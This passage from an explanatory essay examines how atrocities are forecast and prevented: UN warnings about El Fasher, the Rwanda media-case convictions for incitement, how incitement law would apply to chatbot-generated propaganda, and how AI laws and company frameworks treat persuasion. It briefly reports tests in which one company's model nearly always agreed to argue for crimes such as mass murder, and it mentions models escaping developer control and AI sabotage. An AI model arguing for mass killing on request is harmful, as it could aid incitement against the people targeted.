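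The forecasts also don't show what changes would prevent mass killing. Countries that have not accepted a particular protocol to a human rights treaty are at higher risk, but the researchers warn that getting them to sign it would not necessarily prevent mass killing. A large population also predicts mass killing without causing it.

The project leaves out dangerous speech because it lacks suitable data for enough countries and years. A large increase in AI-written incitement would therefore raise a country's score only if it also affected something the model does measure, such as deaths in battle. Even then, the warning could come late, because the researchers published the 2024–25 forecasts in December 2024 using data from 2023.

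The United Nations (2016) uses a checklist instead, the Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes. Eight of its 14 risk factors apply to atrocity crimes in general, and two each are specific to genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Analysts look for signs of each factor. Signs of instability include armed conflict, an abrupt change of regime and mass unemployment.

The UN doesn't rank the factors, because their importance varies from country to country. It considers how they interact more important than how many are present, so analysts don't add them up into a score. It says that atrocity crimes rarely happen unless most or all of the factors are present, but that many societies have some of them and no atrocities. If that is right, the checklist is better at showing where the danger is low than at predicting where atrocities will happen. It gives no probabilities, so it has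 no success rate to compare with the model's.

### The warnings about El Fasher

Governments have failed to act even on specific warnings. During the siege of El Fasher in Sudan, the UN's human rights office repeatedly warned of mass atrocities. After the RSF captured the city in October 2025, its fighters killed thousands of people within days, according to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, quoted in The New Arab's *El Fasher UN decries preventable human rights catastrophe*. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, later told the Security Council that the events "were preventable" but that nobody had heeded the warnings, SBS News reported.

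The warnings named the city and the attackers more than a year in advance, so false alarms can't explain this failure. The UN had no force there that could break the siege, and no government was willing to send one.

Outsiders could also have tried to withhold one material, weapons. The UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, urged the Security Council to halt the flow of weapons into the war, according to UN News (2025). An arms embargo has covered Darfur since 2004. UN experts have described credible allegations that the United Arab Emirates supplied the RSF, which the Emirates deny. An armed group that depends on foreign suppliers has something like a chokepoint, but closing it requires the cooperation of governments that may want the group to win.

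The UN has since warned that El Obeid, a city further east, could face a similar crisis, according to Outlook India's *How Sudan's Civil War Is Following A Deadly Pattern*.

### Trying people for incitement

In December 2003, in what is known as the media case, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted each of three men of genocide, conspiracy, incitement and crimes against humanity. Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had helped found RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze had edited the extremist newspaper *Kangura*.

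In November 2007 the appeals judges overturned much of this, including all three convictions for conspiracy. They agreed that RTLM's broadcasts before 6 April 1994 had stirred up ethnic hatred, but held that it had not been proved that those broadcasts directly called for genocide. They upheld Nahimana's conviction for incitement only because he had failed to prevent or punish his staff's broadcasts after that date. They overturned Barayagwiza's because they were not convinced that he still controlled the station by then. His remaining convictions concerned his part in organizing militiamen. Ngeze remained guilty of incitement through his newspaper. The final sentences ranged from 30 to 35 years.

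The Security Council created the tribunal four months after the genocide ended, so it could not have silenced RTLM. Under the law of incitement, the offence is complete once someone calls for the killing, whether or not anybody obeys, so police could arrest a broadcaster before anyone dies. But in Rwanda the police answered to a government that wanted the broadcasts, so this law, too, works better against small groups than against states.

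In *Of Code and Consequence*, Anand asks how the law would apply if AI produced the incitement. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings. In 1998, the governments negotiating its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, rejected a French-led proposal to let it try companies as well. The court therefore can't convict a chatbot or the company that built it, and a prosecutor would have to find a guilty person.

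A propagandist who asks a chatbot for a genocidal speech and broadcasts it is as responsible as if he had written it himself. Responsibility is much harder to assign if a system that engineers built to hold users' attention starts urging them to kill, because incitement to genocide requires intent and the engineers may not have known what the system was telling people.

Nahimana's remaining conviction is only partly useful as a precedent. The judges held him responsible for announcers he could have stopped, and a company director can likewise stop a chatbot. But that doctrine applies when human subordinates commit crimes, and under the law, a chatbot can't commit one.

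The law also has a gap for private conversations. The crime is "direct and public" incitement, and Anand takes "public" to mean addressing the public at large through mass communication. If a chatbot urged a million people to kill, each in a private conversation, its messages might not count as public. The Rome Statute separately covers someone who privately solicits or induces a crime, but only if another person then commits or attempts it.

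Anand thinks courts first need an agreed definition of AI, because guilt depends on how much control people had over the system. Control matters, but a court could decide who knew about the output and who could have stopped it without defining AI.

### AI laws and company policies

Rules for advanced AI mostly follow the chokepoint argument's list of weapons, and they disagree about persuasion.

| Rule | How much harm it takes | Does it cover persuasion? |
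|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Not as a separate category |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) | No fixed number | Yes, as "harmful manipulation" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No longer |
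| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | "Severe scale", with no number | Yes, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The 2023 version gave thousands of deaths as an example | Not as a separate category |

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Its definition of these risks covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that escape their developers' control. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An AI system that directed killers by itself might fall under that clause, but a militia leader who used a chatbot to write propaganda would probably not. A killing campaign that lasted months might also not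 count as the "one incident" that the definition requires.

The law leaves out propaganda without explanation. Free speech is probably part of the reason, since the US Constitution protects even advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

The EU's code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess whether a model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. Covering decision-makers is sensible, since they would include generals. The code's reasons concern democracy and fundamental rights, and it does not single out mass killing.

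OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, in December 2023. The highest risk level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that the actor could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, without advanced AI.

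Mass killing is severe and irremediable, but it fits the other tests badly. Nobody can ethically measure whether a chatbot makes people kill. Governments can already organize mass killing without AI, so for them the harm is mostly not net new. For a small group it would be net new, but there is little evidence that it is plausible. A ruler using AI to replace soldiers who would refuse to kill passes the tests most easily, but that case doesn't involve persuasion.

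Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe additional harm likely. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include. Its rewritten policy of February 2026 focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

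All three companies forbid customers to use their models to incite violence, even where their frameworks leave out persuasion. Google was the only one of the three with a threshold for manipulation, but in the tests by Kowal and colleagues, its model was the one that nearly always agreed to argue for crimes such as mass murder. The threshold concerns how persuasive a model is, and a company can track that carefully while its model still agrees to requests it should refuse.

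None of these rules does much about a government that uses AI to organize killing. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the US federal government. A supplier can still refuse to serve such a government, as Microsoft partly did with the Israeli military unit. Refusing works only while the government can't get the same service elsewhere or run it on its own computers.
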